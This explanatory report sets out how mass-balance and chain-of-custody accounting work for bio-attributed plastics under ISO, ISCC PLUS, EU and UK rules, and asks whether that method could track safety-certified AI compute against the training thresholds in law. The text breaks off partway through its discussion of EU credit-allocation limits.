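# Mass-balance accounting for bio-based plastics as a model for tracking safety-certified AI compute

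## Chain-of-custody accounting and the AI question it might answer

Mass balance is a bookkeeping method for factories that mix certified and ordinary raw materials. A chemical company feeds plant-based and fossil material into the same equipment, records how much plant-based material went in, and credits that amount to some of the products that come out. It doesn't trace which products physically contain the plant-based material. Mass balance is one type of chain of custody, the rules and records that link a property of an input to a claim about an output. Companies use such rules for timber, fish, metals, farm goods and many other products.

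AI developers face a mixing problem similar to the one in plastics. They train models on large pools of computer chips, and an outside body might audit only some of those pools or review only some of the work. A regulator or customer could then ask which models came from the audited pools or the reviewed work. Could the mass-balance accounting used for bio-based plastics give a useful answer?

INOVYN's *Sustainability Declaration* (2024) is an example of chain-of-custody accounting for plastics. It covers a single delivery of 2,750 kg of PVC, shipped from Belgium to a customer in Sowerby Bridge, England. INOVYN describes the plastic as "100% Bio-attributed PVC" and puts the greenhouse-gas saving at 83%. Naphtha, the light liquid from which the industry makes most plastics, normally comes from crude oil. INOVYN names the raw material for this PVC as renewable naphtha from crude tall oil, a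 by-product of turning pine wood into paper pulp.

That PVC may contain no carbon from trees at all. GZ Media, a company that presses vinyl records, openly acknowledges this in its explainer *Bio-attributed Compound* (2025). Customers sometimes ask for a test pressing in "biovinyl" to compare the sound. GZ Media tells them there is nothing to compare, because no one can tell whether a given batch contains a lot of plant-based material, a little or none.

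This need not be deceptive, although it sounds that way. Suppose a factory takes in 10 tonnes of plant-based naphtha and 90 tonnes of fossil naphtha and, ignoring losses, produces 100 tonnes of plastic. The company may sell only 10 tonnes as bio-attributed and must sell the other 90 with no such claim. Whoever buys the credited 10 tonnes has paid for the use of 10 tonnes of plant-based naphtha in place of fossil naphtha. The two kinds make identical plastic, so the effect on the climate is the same whichever customer receives the plant carbon. The accounting is honest as long as the plant-based input was real, the totals balance, and nobody tells the buyer that the plastic they received was physically made from plants.

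The "100%" can only refer to the carbon feedstock, because chlorine, which comes from salt, makes up more than half the weight of PVC. INOVYN's greenhouse figure also counts the carbon dioxide that the trees absorbed, calculated from the carbon in the bio-naphtha, although those carbon atoms may now be in another customer's product.

### Five models, from the strongest physical link to the weakest

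The international standard *Chain of custody* (ISO 22095, 2020) defines five ways of keeping such records. Adrian Henriques, who led the project, listed them in order of strength in a 2020 explainer for BSI, the British standards body. The table illustrates them with examples from ordinary shopping.

| Model | What the rules require | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Material from one source stays apart from everything else, all the way to the buyer | Honey from one named beekeeper |
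| Segregated | Material from several certified sources may mix, but never with uncertified material | Organic milk pooled from many organic farms |
| Controlled blending | Certified and uncertified material mix in a known proportion, which holds for every output | Copier paper with 30% recycled fibre in every ream |
| Mass balance | The two kinds mix, and over a set period the company claims no more than went in; one item may hold more, less or none | LEGO bricks |
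| Book and claim | The certificate for the property can travel separately from the goods | A green electricity tariff |

The LEGO Group's *Mass balance* page says that 60% of the resin the company bought in 2025 was certified, but that it can't guarantee how much renewable content any individual brick has. Annette Stube, the company's sustainability chief, makes the same admission in *Mass balance without guardrails becomes a risk* (2026). She wants common rules for the method because she thinks loose claims could discredit it. She also calls it a stepping stone toward the goal of physically renewable bricks.

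People often confuse the bottom two rows, mass balance and book and claim. GZ Media explains mass balance by comparing it to buying renewable electricity, where the customer's socket delivers the same current as before. The comparison is fine as an intuition, but ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), the newer part of the series that covers book and claim, uses the electricity grid as an example of book and claim. A wind farm can sell its certificate to one company and its power to another, whereas a PVC maker working under mass balance has to pass the credit to its customer along with a delivery of actual PVC.

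ISO distinguishes two kinds of buyer expectation. An item-based expectation is that the product the buyer receives has the property. A market-based expectation is that the market as a whole delivers the property, on average or in the stated proportion, whatever the buyer's own product contains. Honey from the named beekeeper meets an item-based expectation, and so does organic milk, unless the buyer also wants to know which farm it came from. Controlled blending meets it for the stated percentage. Mass balance and book and claim meet only a market-based expectation, and ISO wants the label to make that clear.

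A company may use the same chain-of-custody model as its supplier or a physically weaker one, but never a stronger one. Once a supplier has mixed the material and kept only a mass-balance account, nobody further down the chain can turn the result back into a segregated product. Henriques concludes that the weakest model anywhere in a supply chain describes the whole chain. This matters for computing because developers often rent chips from cloud providers. If the provider's records can't tie the audited chips to a customer, the customer can't restore the link by keeping better records of its own.

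### Bio-based and bio-attributed

The plastics industry calls a plastic *bio-based* if it physically contains carbon from biomass, and *bio-attributed* if it is assigned credit for biomass in the accounts, regardless of what it contains.

A laboratory can check how much of a plastic's carbon came from recent plants by measuring its carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Living plants take in carbon-14 from the air, while the carbon-14 in fossil carbon decayed long ago. European Bioplastics, the bioplastics industry's trade association, would reserve the word "biobased" for content that someone can verify this way. Its position paper *Mass balance approach for the use of biobased feedstock for polymer production* accepts that a bio-attributed product may or may not contain plant carbon. PlasticsEurope's *Mass balance approach to accelerate the use of renewable feedstocks* (2020) is stricter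 in tone, even though it comes from the makers of conventional plastics. It says companies must not call bio-attributed products bio-based.

Usage hasn't settled, though. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Bio-based plastics in a sustainable and circular bioeconomy* (2026), counts "attributed (or certified) bio-based plastics" as one of three types of bio-based plastic. The other two are drop-in plastics and dedicated plastics. Drop-in plastics, such as polyethylene made from sugar-cane ethanol, are chemically identical to their fossil versions but contain plant carbon that a laboratory can measure. Dedicated plastics, such as polylactic acid, have a distinct chemistry. The meaning of "bio-based" can therefore differ from one policy document to another.

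Plant-based material is hard to keep separate, mainly because of the equipment. Naphtha goes into a steam cracker, a very large furnace complex that breaks it into ethylene, propylene and other small molecules, which further plants turn into many different plastics. A little bio-naphtha added to the cracker spreads through all of them. PlasticsEurope describes the result as dilution, plus dispersion over time and distance. A company that wanted a separate stream would need its own cracker and downstream plants, or would have to run the existing ones only on plant-based feed for a while, and that feed is usually in short supply.

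According to the Joint Research Centre's comparison of the three routes, drop-in and dedicated plastics need new plants, while the attributed route, which uses mass balance, needs new facilities only to treat the inputs before or after processing. Separate production also costs buyers more. Bio-based polyethylene sells at a premium of 15 to 30%, and a 2020 survey found limited willingness to pay high premiums. Bio-based and biodegradable plastics together made up about 0.5% of world plastics production in 2025. Mass balance lets a company start with whatever bio-naphtha it can get, in plants that already exist. However, in the same comparison, the attributed route is the only one of the three that does not enable a phase-out of fossil feedstock.

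### Chips, training runs and the legal thresholds

In AI, the raw material is computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes it as one of three technical inputs to an AI model, along with data and algorithms. Compute comes from specialised chips. A large developer wires thousands of them together into a cluster, normally inside a data centre, which supplies the power and cooling. Some developers own their clusters and others rent them from a cloud provider.

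Training uses the most computing power of any part of making a model. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly as chips process the data. A *training run* is one continuous or linked use of computing power to produce or change a model's weights. The definition includes linked uses because developers pause runs, restart them, and return later to refine a finished model.

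The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much computing a run used, much as kilowatt-hours measure electricity, while FLOP/s measures speed. If a chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a round number for illustration, ten thousand of them would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than nine months to reach 10^26.

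Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original run. New York's RAISE Act also uses a 10^26 threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

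All three laws apply to each model separately, based on how much compute it used, and none gives a model credit for using certified compute. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If it splits the total evenly among ten models, each exceeds the European threshold but not California's. If it uses the total on one model, that model exceeds both. An inspector who knows only the company's total therefore can't tell which models the laws cover.

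### What a certified-compute account would have to do

*Certified compute* means computing work that carries a stated, checked property. The property needs naming every time, because an audit of a data centre's security is different from a safety review of a particular run, which covers what the developer is training and what precautions it has taken. ISO warns that having a chain-of-custody system establishes nothing, on its own, about the conditions of production, so someone must separately decide what "safe" or "audited" means and check it.

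Suppose a developer or cloud provider has, over some period, a measured quantity of compute with a stated safety property and a further quantity without it. If it doesn't record which chips did which training run, can it credit the certified quantity to runs of its choice in its accounts and make a claim that a regulator or customer should believe?

A provider might sell 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, 30 million of them in audited data centres. Using the plastics industry's method, it could credit all 30 million to one customer's new model, even if that model was trained in an unaudited building. The account would balance, but nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

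ISO allows a chain of custody to carry properties of the production process that leave no trace in the product. One of its examples is the absence of child labour. This weakens the objection that an audit can't be balanced because it isn't a substance.

ISO's 2020 standard excludes "services as final outputs", and renting out chips by the hour looks very much like a service. The 2026 part on book and claim defines a product as any good or service, so it might allow certificates for compute. A company that wanted to put an ISO label on a compute account would have to argue that the standard applies.

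Plastics and AI compute also differ in two more fundamental ways. First, plastics buyers can accept a market-based claim because the climate benefit doesn't depend on who gets the molecules, but a safety review may be worth something only to the run that was reviewed. Second, a good average can hide one dangerous run. If a developer reviews nine modest runs and skips the tenth, and the tenth produces a model that can help people break into power stations, the nine reviews don't make that model any safer.

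The other difference is that compute may not need mass balance, or may need it only for some properties, such as the security of a whole site, depending on which claims people want to make and how good the logs are. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), the part of the series that covers mass balance, recommends the method where chain-of-custody models with a stronger physical link aren't feasible. They often aren't feasible in a cracker, because the process removes any sign of which source a molecule came from. A data centre's operator assigns particular chips to particular jobs and can log the assignment.

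As of December 2026, no published scheme appears to apply mass-balance attribution to safety-certified compute. The closest existing ideas are compute accounting and tradable compute permits. On compute accounting, Sastry and colleagues discuss mandatory reporting of training compute by developers and cloud providers, an international registry of AI chips, and ways of monitoring workloads without exposing private data. The proposed permits would give companies a right to use a given amount of computing, which they could buy and sell. Both ideas concern how much compute someone has or uses, and neither transfers a safety property from one batch of computing to another on paper. Mass-balance accounting for plastics is already in use, with standards and auditors, but accounting for certified compute is so far only a design exercise, and any rules or figures for it are untested analysis.

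## Keeping an account of bio-content in a plastics plant

A plant that blends bio-naphtha into its ordinary feed has to work out how many tonnes of product it may sell as bio-attributed. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but deciding which tonnes count, where, and for how long is harder, and several rulebooks cover these decisions. ISO's mass balance standard, published in January 2026, sets out a general method for any industry. ISCC PLUS and REDcert2 are private certification schemes that chemical companies join. BASF, the German chemical company, certifies its biomass-balanced products under one or the other, according to its *Biomass Balance Approach* page.

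The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1425* (2026) sets out a more detailed procedure for calculating recycled content in PET drinks bottles. Its preamble restricts the method to those bottles, and makers of bio-attributed plastic don't have to follow it. But oil from plastic waste goes into the same steam crackers as bio-naphtha and becomes indistinguishable in the same kind of mixture, and the Decision specifies exactly how to credit it. It calls material from consumers' plastic waste "eligible material". The calculation works the same way if bio-naphtha is treated as the eligible material.

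### Certifying the feedstock

Before a tonne of bio-naphtha enters the books, somebody has to certify that it came from sustainable biomass.

GUTcert's *ISCC PLUS certification requirements* (2024), a summary by a German certifier, explains that the paper trail for crops under ISCC PLUS (International Sustainability and Carbon Certification) starts with a self-declaration, signed by the farm, that its crop meets the scheme's criteria. The declaration can cover one delivery or up to a year of them. The company that collects the crop keeps the declaration on file and produces it if an auditor makes a random check. Every later credit depends on that document, including the credits of a chemical plant that has never dealt with the farm.

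Umweltbundesamt's *„ISCC PLUS“-Zertifizierung* (2026), a fact sheet from Germany's federal environment agency, lists the scheme's accepted inputs as waste and residues, farm and forest biomass, and raw materials from renewable energy. The fact sheet adds that certified sites must obey the environmental laws that apply to them, but the scheme doesn't otherwise consider the environmental effects of manufacturing. Greenhouse-gas figures are a voluntary add-on, so a saving like the 83% that INOVYN states for its PVC needs a separate calculation beyond the feedstock certificate.

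GUTcert's *Supply Chain Certification* page says that under REDcert2, the sustainable raw material must come from a company certified under REDcert or under FSC or PEFC, the two big forestry labels. Other systems qualify if the Sustainable Agriculture Initiative has evaluated them positively.

ISO leaves the choice of criteria to the "requirements setter", its term for whoever writes the rules for a particular chain of custody. This can be a regulator, an independent programme or a company in the chain. A manufacturer could therefore write and follow its own rules and still be working within the ISO standard. ISO admits that companies apply mass balance differently, which may confuse people and make mass balance less credible. Its remedy is a designation system, a standard way of stating which design choices an account uses. A buyer who sees only the standard's number on a document should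 ask who set the requirements.

### Drawing the boundary and fixing the period

The system boundary is the area within which credited inputs and claimed outputs must balance. ISO lets the requirements setter draw it around a single process, a site, several sites or a transport operation. One organisation, or one common management system, must control everything inside the boundary. Outsourced work also stays inside it, so sending material to a contractor for processing doesn't count as a sale.

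The certified input must physically enter the boundary. ISO also tells the organisation to establish whether any of that input could physically be in the output. For example, bio-naphtha can't end up in plastic from a plant that has no pipe, truck or ship connecting it to the cracker. The requirements setter decides whether the account needs such a physical link, and the standard allows a company to transfer credits between sites without one under certain conditions.

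The Commission chose the narrow option. Credits may not move between companies or between facilities, where a facility is one or more plants on the same site under the same operator's control. The Commission's stated reason is that transfers would complicate both the calculation and the checking. A company with credits at one site and a customer at another can still ship the credited material itself, along with its documents.

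This choice affects what a claim means. If the boundary surrounds one site, the buyer knows that bio-naphtha went into the equipment that made the product, or at least into equipment next to it. If it takes in plants hundreds of kilometres apart, the buyer knows only that the company used bio-naphtha somewhere, and the account comes close to book and claim.

Both private schemes certify by site. TÜV NORD CERT, another German certifier, audits each location of a multi-site company separately under ISCC PLUS and REDcert2. A credit may still be able to move between two certified sites, depending on the scheme's chain-of-custody rules.

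The account must also balance within a set time, called the reconciliation period (ISO calls it the "balancing period"). The Decision caps this period at three months. ISCC EU, the sister scheme for biofuels, always uses three months, and GUTcert notes that ISCC EU also requires a separate balance for each location and each type of material. ISO sets no universal period and asks the requirements setter to choose one that suits the operation.

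A long period is convenient when bio-naphtha arrives in occasional shiploads, but it also lets a company sell bio-attributed plastic before buying the bio-naphtha to back it. With a twelve-month period and a check only at the end, a plant could sell the plastic in January and plan to buy the bio-naphtha in November. If the supplier then had nothing to deliver, customers would already have made their own claims based on the plastic they bought.

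### Measuring what goes in

The plant has to record the fossil feed as carefully as the certified feed, because no one can calculate the bio-naphtha's share without knowing the total feed. According to GUTcert's summary of ISCC PLUS, collectors must list sustainable and non-sustainable incoming goods in full.

According to Umweltbundesamt, the records behind those entries include weighbridge tickets, waybills, suppliers' sustainability declarations, and opening and closing stocks. Companies must also state the capacity of their storage tanks. If they rent storage elsewhere, the movements in the mass balance must exactly match the actual changes in stock there. Stock figures are a useful check because an inspector can measure the stock and compare it with the books. For example, books that show 400 tonnes of bio-naphtha in a tank that holds 250 must be wrong.

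Under the Decision, operators can take the quantity of eligible input from the supplier's declaration or their own internal documents. The calculation must use operating data that come from the actual process and are representative of the period, so a textbook yield for crackers in general wouldn't be enough.

For some liquid feeds, it also requires a physical test. Oil from plastic waste often contains heavy fractions that a steam cracker can't process. If a refinery blends that oil with fossil oil and sends only the lighter part to the cracker, the original blend's proportions may overstate the share of waste-derived oil that reaches the cracker. The operator has to find the highest boiling point the cracker can accept, then measure how much of the eligible oil, and how much of the whole blend, evaporates at that temperature.

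For example, a blend of 1,000 tonnes might include 200 tonnes of oil from plastic waste (the figures are invented). If 600 tonnes of the blend evaporates at the limit, and 90 tonnes of that is oil from waste, the ratio is 15%. If 500 tonnes of the blend goes into the cracker, the operator may count 75 tonnes as eligible. The simple proportion in the blend, 20%, would have given 100 tonnes. An operator may use that simple proportion only with verifiable evidence that the test isn't technically feasible.

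The waste oil rule shows more generally that a bookkeeping method can include a measurement where a plain average would mislead, even if the rest of the account relies on paper records.

### Converting inputs into credits

A tonne of feed seldom makes a tonne of product. The conversion factor is the amount of output with the claimed property that each unit of input can support, after losses.

The weight of a feedstock alone is a poor guide to how much product it can make. For example, a plant can make ethylene by removing water from sugar-cane ethanol, but 46 tonnes of ethanol yields at most 28 tonnes of ethylene, because the other 18 tonnes leaves as water. The conversion factor is about 0.61, so a company that credited 100 tonnes of ethylene for 100 tonnes of ethanol would be claiming at least 39 tonnes too much.

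REDcert2 starts from the product. According to GUTcert, each certified product needs a reference formulation, a recipe stating how much fossil raw material the substance requires. The company can also use its actual formulations from the past three years. It then has to replace the fossil amount with an equivalent amount of certified material somewhere in its network of plants. The scheme bases its balance on chemical valences, the numbers of bonds that atoms can form. This presumably lets it compare feedstocks by what can be made from them as well as by weight, which would matter for an input like ethanol.

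Under the Decision, the calculation runs forwards, from the input to every output. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of naphtha, including 100 tonnes of bio-naphtha, enter a steam cracker in one quarter. Every output starts with the same bio-based share as the input, 10%.

| Output | Weight (t) | Bio-naphtha allocated at 10% (t) | Credit that remains (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Propylene | 150 | 15 | 15 |
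| Other chemicals | 250 | 25 | 25 |
| Fuels | 250 | 25 | 0 |
| Losses | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |

The last column is each allocation multiplied by what the Decision calls a dual-use factor. The factor is 1 for outputs that become plastics or other materials and 0 for fuels and losses. Fuels include any gas the plant burns to heat its own furnaces. The company bought 100 tonnes of bio-naphtha, but the 30 tonnes allocated to fuels and losses don't count, so it has 70 tonnes of credit.

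Some outputs could become either fuel or plastic. For liquids and gases of this kind, the factor is the share that the operator can prove is going toward materials, which sensibly puts the burden of proof on the operator. For solids, like char, the factor is 0, because the Commission doesn't expect anyone to turn char into high-value materials at a relevant scale soon. Suppose 50 of the 250 tonnes of other chemicals in the table were such a liquid, and the operator could prove a material use for 60% of it. The liquid's allocated bio-naphtha would fall from 5 tonnes to 3, and the plant's total credit from 70 tonnes to 68.

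The industry calls this approach "fuel-use excluded". Without the deduction, the company could attribute all 100 tonnes to its plastics, including carbon it had already burned as fuel. The Commission's legal reason is that the EU's definition of recycling doesn't cover turning waste into fuel, which doesn't apply to bio-naphtha. One could argue that bio-derived fuel gas also displaces fossil fuel, but that would be a reason to credit the fuel, and it's much harder to see why it should raise the bio-content figure on a plastic bottle.

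The 70 tonnes is first split into 30 for ethylene, 15 for propylene and 25 for the other chemicals. The Decision lets the operator move credit among them within limits, and this practice has caused much of the dispute over mass balance.

After the cracker, an operator needs a new calculation point whenever the material changes chemically or physically, or mixes with something else. If a polymer plant takes the ethylene with its 30 tonnes of credit and loses 2% in processing, the polyethylene carries 29.4 tonnes of credit. Once one company in the chain has used mass balance, every company after it has to use it too.

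### Two ways of running the ledger

ISO recognises two methods of keeping the account, and the difference between them is mostly about what happens to a surplus.

In the credit method, the certified input generates credits when it enters the boundary. The property then exists only as an entry in a credit account until the company assigns it to an output. The company can apply the conversion factor either when it records credits or when it withdraws them. In the cracker example, it could record 70 credits on arrival and withdraw one for each tonne it sells as bio-attributed, or record 100 and withdraw about 1.43 for each tonne. Either way, it can sell 70 tonnes as bio-attributed. A company that forgot the factor would overclaim by 30 tonnes, so an auditor needs to know at which step it was meant to be applied.

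Under the rolling average percentage method, the company calculates the average certified share of its inputs over a moving window and applies that percentage to its outputs, without using credits. Suppose a plant takes in the same tonnage every month, and bio-naphtha makes up 5% in January, 10% in February and 15% in March. With a three-month window, the plant can claim 10% at the end of March. If April's share is 20%, January drops out of the window and the figure rises to 15%. The company must attribute whatever it received within the claim period and can't carry any of it forward.

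The rolling average is easier to explain to a customer, and it gives the plant less room to save up credits for a favoured product. The credit method suits a plant with irregular deliveries and a few buyers who want to claim a high bio-content. It also leaves more decisions to the account holder, so an auditor has more to check.

### Issuing declarations and closing the balance

When material credited with bio-content leaves the plant, a document must record the credit for the next company. ISCC PLUS requires a sustainability declaration for every delivery. According to GUTcert, the company must also enter all incoming and outgoing goods in its booking system for the period, and it can pass material on as "ISCC Compliant" only if it meets both requirements.

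The Commission's template shows what such a document needs to contain. The supplier gives the batch number, the total weight, the weight of eligible material and the resulting percentage. It names the recycling technologies involved and the amount of material from each. It must also say whether it or any earlier supplier used mass balance accounting, and identify the certificates of those that did, so the buyer can see whether the percentage came from an account. The supplier's customer must keep the declaration for at least five years. A trader that neither changes nor mixes the material just passes on the declaration it received.

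At the end of the period, the company compares the credits it had with the claims it made. Suppose the cracker's operator starts the first quarter with no credits, earns 70 tonnes of credit and sells 55 tonnes as bio-attributed, leaving 15 tonnes of credit. In the next quarter, only 50 tonnes of bio-naphtha arrives, which gives 35 tonnes of credit at the same yields. The operator can then sell up to 50 tonnes as bio-attributed, using the 35 tonnes of new credit and the 15 left over.

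The Decision allows a surplus to move into the next period in this way and sets no expiry date. ISO also allows this under the credit method, provided the credits are still valid. The Decision forbids a negative balance at any time, while ISO requires a balance of zero or more at the end of the period and says the account should reflect the true balance throughout.

The stricter wording prevents an operator from selling bio-content it has not yet received. For example, an operator with an empty account might sell 20 tonnes as bio-attributed on day 10 of a quarter and receive its bio-naphtha on day 60. A check of the balance on the last day would find no shortfall, even though the account had been overdrawn for fifty days. To enforce the stricter rule, an auditor needs dated entries for every receipt and sale.

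### Who checks the account

Under ISCC PLUS, an accredited certification body has to visit the site, and a certificate lasts one year. ISCC must approve any exception to the visit, and exceptions are only for events beyond anyone's control. If someone suspects fraud or a breach, auditors can return during the year, without warning if necessary. According to Umweltbundesamt, ISCC also checks the auditors' work. It examines the paperwork for every certificate its certification bodies issue, and runs its own "integrity assessments" of certified companies, which it selects after complaints or at random using risk criteria. It publishes a register of all certificates, so a buyer can look up a supplier. According to GUTcert's *REDcert2 certification* page, a REDcert2 certificate also lasts a year, after which the company needs a new audit.

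Anyone designing an account from these rules should check which edition they are using. Umweltbundesamt's analysis is based on documents as they stood in October 2024, several of which were general documents of the fuels scheme, ISCC EU. DIN CERTCO's *Certification Scheme Sustainable Biomass ISCC* (2026), which lists the rules the certifier audits against, includes ISCC PLUS's own documents on governance, traceability, risk and chain of custody. According to that list, the mass-balance requirements are in section 9.4 of the ISCC PLUS System Document and in a separate document, ISCC PLUS 203-2.

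The Decision requires yearly on-site verification of each facility that uses mass balance to process material in non-polymer form, such as oil or naphtha. Small and medium-sized companies need it only every three years. The verifier must be accredited and independent of the operator. It first analyses where a serious misstatement could arise, looking also at the operator's immediate suppliers and customers, and then plans its sampling around those risks.

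The verifier then lists all relevant inputs with their suppliers and all relevant outputs with their customers. It examines how the operator allocated the eligible material and looks for discrepancies between the bookkeeping system and the inputs, outputs and balances. Companies further down the chain that only melt and shape polymer don't need this verification. They pass on copies of the certificates until these reach the company that puts the bottles on the market, where national authorities collect them.

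These checks are good at catching a plant that sells more than it bought, because the two lists won't match. They are weaker against a false statement made several companies upstream. The plant's auditor can confirm that a valid-looking declaration came with the bio-naphtha, but usually can't inspect the farm or the waste collector, so the account depends on other auditors having checked the earlier stages. The three-year interval between audits for smaller firms is also long. With a balancing period of three months, up to twelve accounts could close between visits.

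### What a laboratory can check

*Analyse und Bewertung von Zertifizierungssystemen für Recycling-Kunststoffe* (Heni, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2026) reports that no recognised chemical or physical method can precisely determine the recycled content of a plastic product. Companies have to prove it through records instead. In this respect AI compute is closer to recycled plastic than to bio-based plastic, because nobody can tell from a finished model's weights whether the data centre that trained it had passed an audit.

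Biomass can be detected in a plastic because it contains carbon-14, which fossil carbon lacks. Two widely used standards for measuring the share of carbon that comes from biomass are the American ASTM D6866 and the European EN 16640. The laboratory typically burns a small sample, collects the carbon dioxide and measures how much of the carbon is carbon-14. A plastic with half the carbon-14 level of fresh plant material gets about half its carbon from biomass.

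The laboratory has to correct for the carbon-14 that nuclear weapons tests added to the air in the 1950s and 1960s. Wood that grew in those years contains extra carbon-14, so products from old trees can give slightly high readings. ASTM D6866 gives biological carbon as a share of organic carbon, while EN 16640 can give it as a share of all carbon. These two figures differ if the plastic contains a mineral filler like chalk, which contains inorganic carbon.

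This test can show that a "bio-based" label is wrong, for example if a company sells polyethylene as 100% bio-based and the laboratory finds 10% biological carbon. It is almost useless for checking a bio-attributed product. In the cracker example, if the operator feeds the bio-naphtha evenly through the quarter, all 300 tonnes of ethylene will contain roughly 10% biological carbon. The operator might sell 30 tonnes as fully bio-attributed and the other 270 tonnes with no claim, but samples from both lots would give the same result. If the operator had instead run all the bio-naphtha through in one week, the bio-attributed ethylene might contain no biological carbon, and the account could still be correct.

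A positive reading doesn't confirm the credit either. A customer who finds 10% biological carbon in a delivery can tell only from the ledger whether the operator has already sold that credit to somebody else.

Radiocarbon testing is more useful at the plant's entrance. Unblended bio-naphtha should consist almost entirely of biological carbon, so a low reading would show that somebody had mixed in fossil naphtha. But the test can't show that the biomass was waste or that the farm followed the rules, since used cooking oil and fresh palm oil both contain modern carbon. The certificate has to support those claims.

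Another European standard, EN 16785-2, uses records to determine bio-based content through a "material balance". This method describes the content of the product, so its purpose differs from that of mass balance despite the similar name. The assessor takes a representative batch from a production unit, adds up the biomass-derived inputs and follows them through the process to find what fraction of the product's weight came from biomass.

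Bio-content calculated by weight can differ from a radiocarbon result even when both are correct. For example, a manufacturer can make PET from plant-based ethylene glycol and fossil terephthalic acid. The glycol supplies two of the ten carbon atoms in each repeating unit, so a radiocarbon test gives 20%. The glycol also supplies oxygen and hydrogen, so the plant-derived part is about 31% of the weight.

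A material balance for the evenly fed cracker would put the bio-based content of the ethylene at about 10%. Bookkeeping could not change that figure, even for the 30 tonnes that the operator sells as fully bio-attributed.

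## Assigning the credits to particular products and wording the claim

The cracker's operator has 70 tonnes of credit for the quarter and 700 tonnes of products that can carry it: 300 tonnes of ethylene, 150 of propylene and 250 of other chemicals. How the operator assigns the credit affects what each customer can claim and how much the operator can charge, but not where the bio-naphtha physically went in the plant.

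Under *proportional attribution*, the operator assigns every product the same bio-based share as the mixed feed, and so sells all 700 tonnes as 10% bio-attributed. With even feeding, the products also physically contain roughly that share.

*Free attribution*, also known as non-proportional attribution, lets the operator choose which products get the credit. The operator can move the 40 tonnes of credit from the propylene and the other chemicals to the ethylene, which then has all 70 tonnes. The operator can spread this credit evenly, making all 300 tonnes of ethylene about 23% bio-attributed, or sell 70 tonnes as 100% bio-attributed and the other 230 tonnes with no claim. Either way, the propylene and the other chemicals are sold as ordinary fossil products.

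A company can divide credit proportionally between products and still choose which tonnes of each product receive it. *Market instruments explained* (Straub, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the climate research group NewClimate Institute, uses "allocation" for dividing credit between product groups, such as ethylene and propylene, and "attribution" for assigning it within a group. An operator could give ethylene its proportional 30 tonnes of credit, then assign all of it to 30 tonnes of ethylene and sell those at 100%. According to the briefing, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of rules for company emissions reports, requires proportional sharing between groups. A buyer who hears that a supplier's account is "proportional" should therefore ask whether credit is also spread evenly within each group.

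### How much credit there is to assign

In 2023 the UK government consulted on whether its Plastic Packaging Tax should recognise mass balance for chemically recycled plastic, which companies make by breaking plastic waste down into raw materials. The consultation described four methods of assigning credit. One is proportional. The other three let a business put its credit on whichever eligible products it likes, but differ in how much credit it must give up first:

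- Under the *polymer-only* method, the business gives up the credit for everything that doesn't become a polymer, including fuels and pharmaceuticals.
- Under the *fuel-exempt* method, which the EU calls fuel-use excluded, it gives up only the credit for fuels.
- Under what the UK calls *free allocation*, it keeps even the credit for fuels.

The table applies all four to the cracker, assuming that all the ethylene and propylene become polymers and none of the other chemicals do. It deducts the 5 tonnes allocated to losses in every case.

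| Method | Credit available for ethylene (t) | Claim if spread over all 300 t | Ethylene that could sell as 100% attributed (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 30 | 10% | 0 |
| Polymer-only | 45 | 15% | 45 |
| Fuel-use excluded | 70 | 23% | 70 |
| Free, with fuel credit included | 95 | 32% | 95 |

The names are misleading. The UK has rejected "free allocation", but a company that follows the fuel-exempt method still decides which products get the credit, and that is free attribution in the ordinary sense.

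The choice of attribution method matters more when the law sets a threshold, as the UK tax does by exempting packaging that contains at least 30% recycled plastic. Suppose the cracker's 100 tonnes of special feed were oil from plastic waste, and all the ethylene went into packaging. With proportional attribution, every tonne would be 10% recycled and none would be exempt. The polymer-only method would let the operator bring 150 tonnes up to exactly 30%, and the fuel-exempt method 233 tonnes. If fuel credit were included, all 300 tonnes could qualify. Going beyond 30% brings no further tax benefit, so this operator would spread its credit more thinly than one supplying a brand that wants to advertise 100%.

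The UK government's *Plastic Packaging Tax* (2024) summarises 91 responses to the consultation, including 42 from businesses, 25 from trade bodies and 7 from NGOs. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that credit for fuel should not be assigned to plastic, but they disagreed about which allocation method to use. Environmental groups and makers of non-plastic packaging tended to favour the proportional method, parts of the waste sector preferred polymer-only, and petrochemical companies and many packaging producers wanted fuel-exempt. The government chose fuel-exempt, saying it balanced the incentive to invest against the integrity of the tax and consumer confidence. Circular Online's *HMRC sets mass-balance requirements for chemically recycled plastic* notes that the British Plastics Federation, the industry's trade association, had sought this approach.

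The UK will accept mass balance for its Plastic Packaging Tax from 1 April 2027. According to the government's *Preparing to use a mass balance approach for Plastic Packaging Tax*, all of a business's chemically recycled plastic will count as virgin plastic if the business doesn't use mass balance. The UK tax authority's rules, in HMRC's *Minimum certification requirements for businesses to use a mass balance approach* (2026), are looser than the EU's in one respect. They allow a company to transfer credit between its own sites under certain conditions, such as when a pipeline connects them. A British plant that received no recycled feed could therefore sell credited ethylene, which the EU's rules for drinks bottles would forbid.

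### The EU's three limits on moving credit

The European Commission's Decision on drinks bottles begins with the proportional split and the deduction for fuels and losses. Article 7(6) then lets the operator reallocate what remains, on three conditions. The Commission describes their purpose as "chemical traceability", meaning that a product shouldn't carry more credit than the amount of eligible material it could theoretically contain.

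First, the operator must be able to prove that a feasible chemical process could turn the eligible input into the output. With naphtha as the input, ethylene meets this condition but chlorine doesn't, because naphtha contains no chlorine. The operator doesn't have to show that any of the eligible material actually went through that process.

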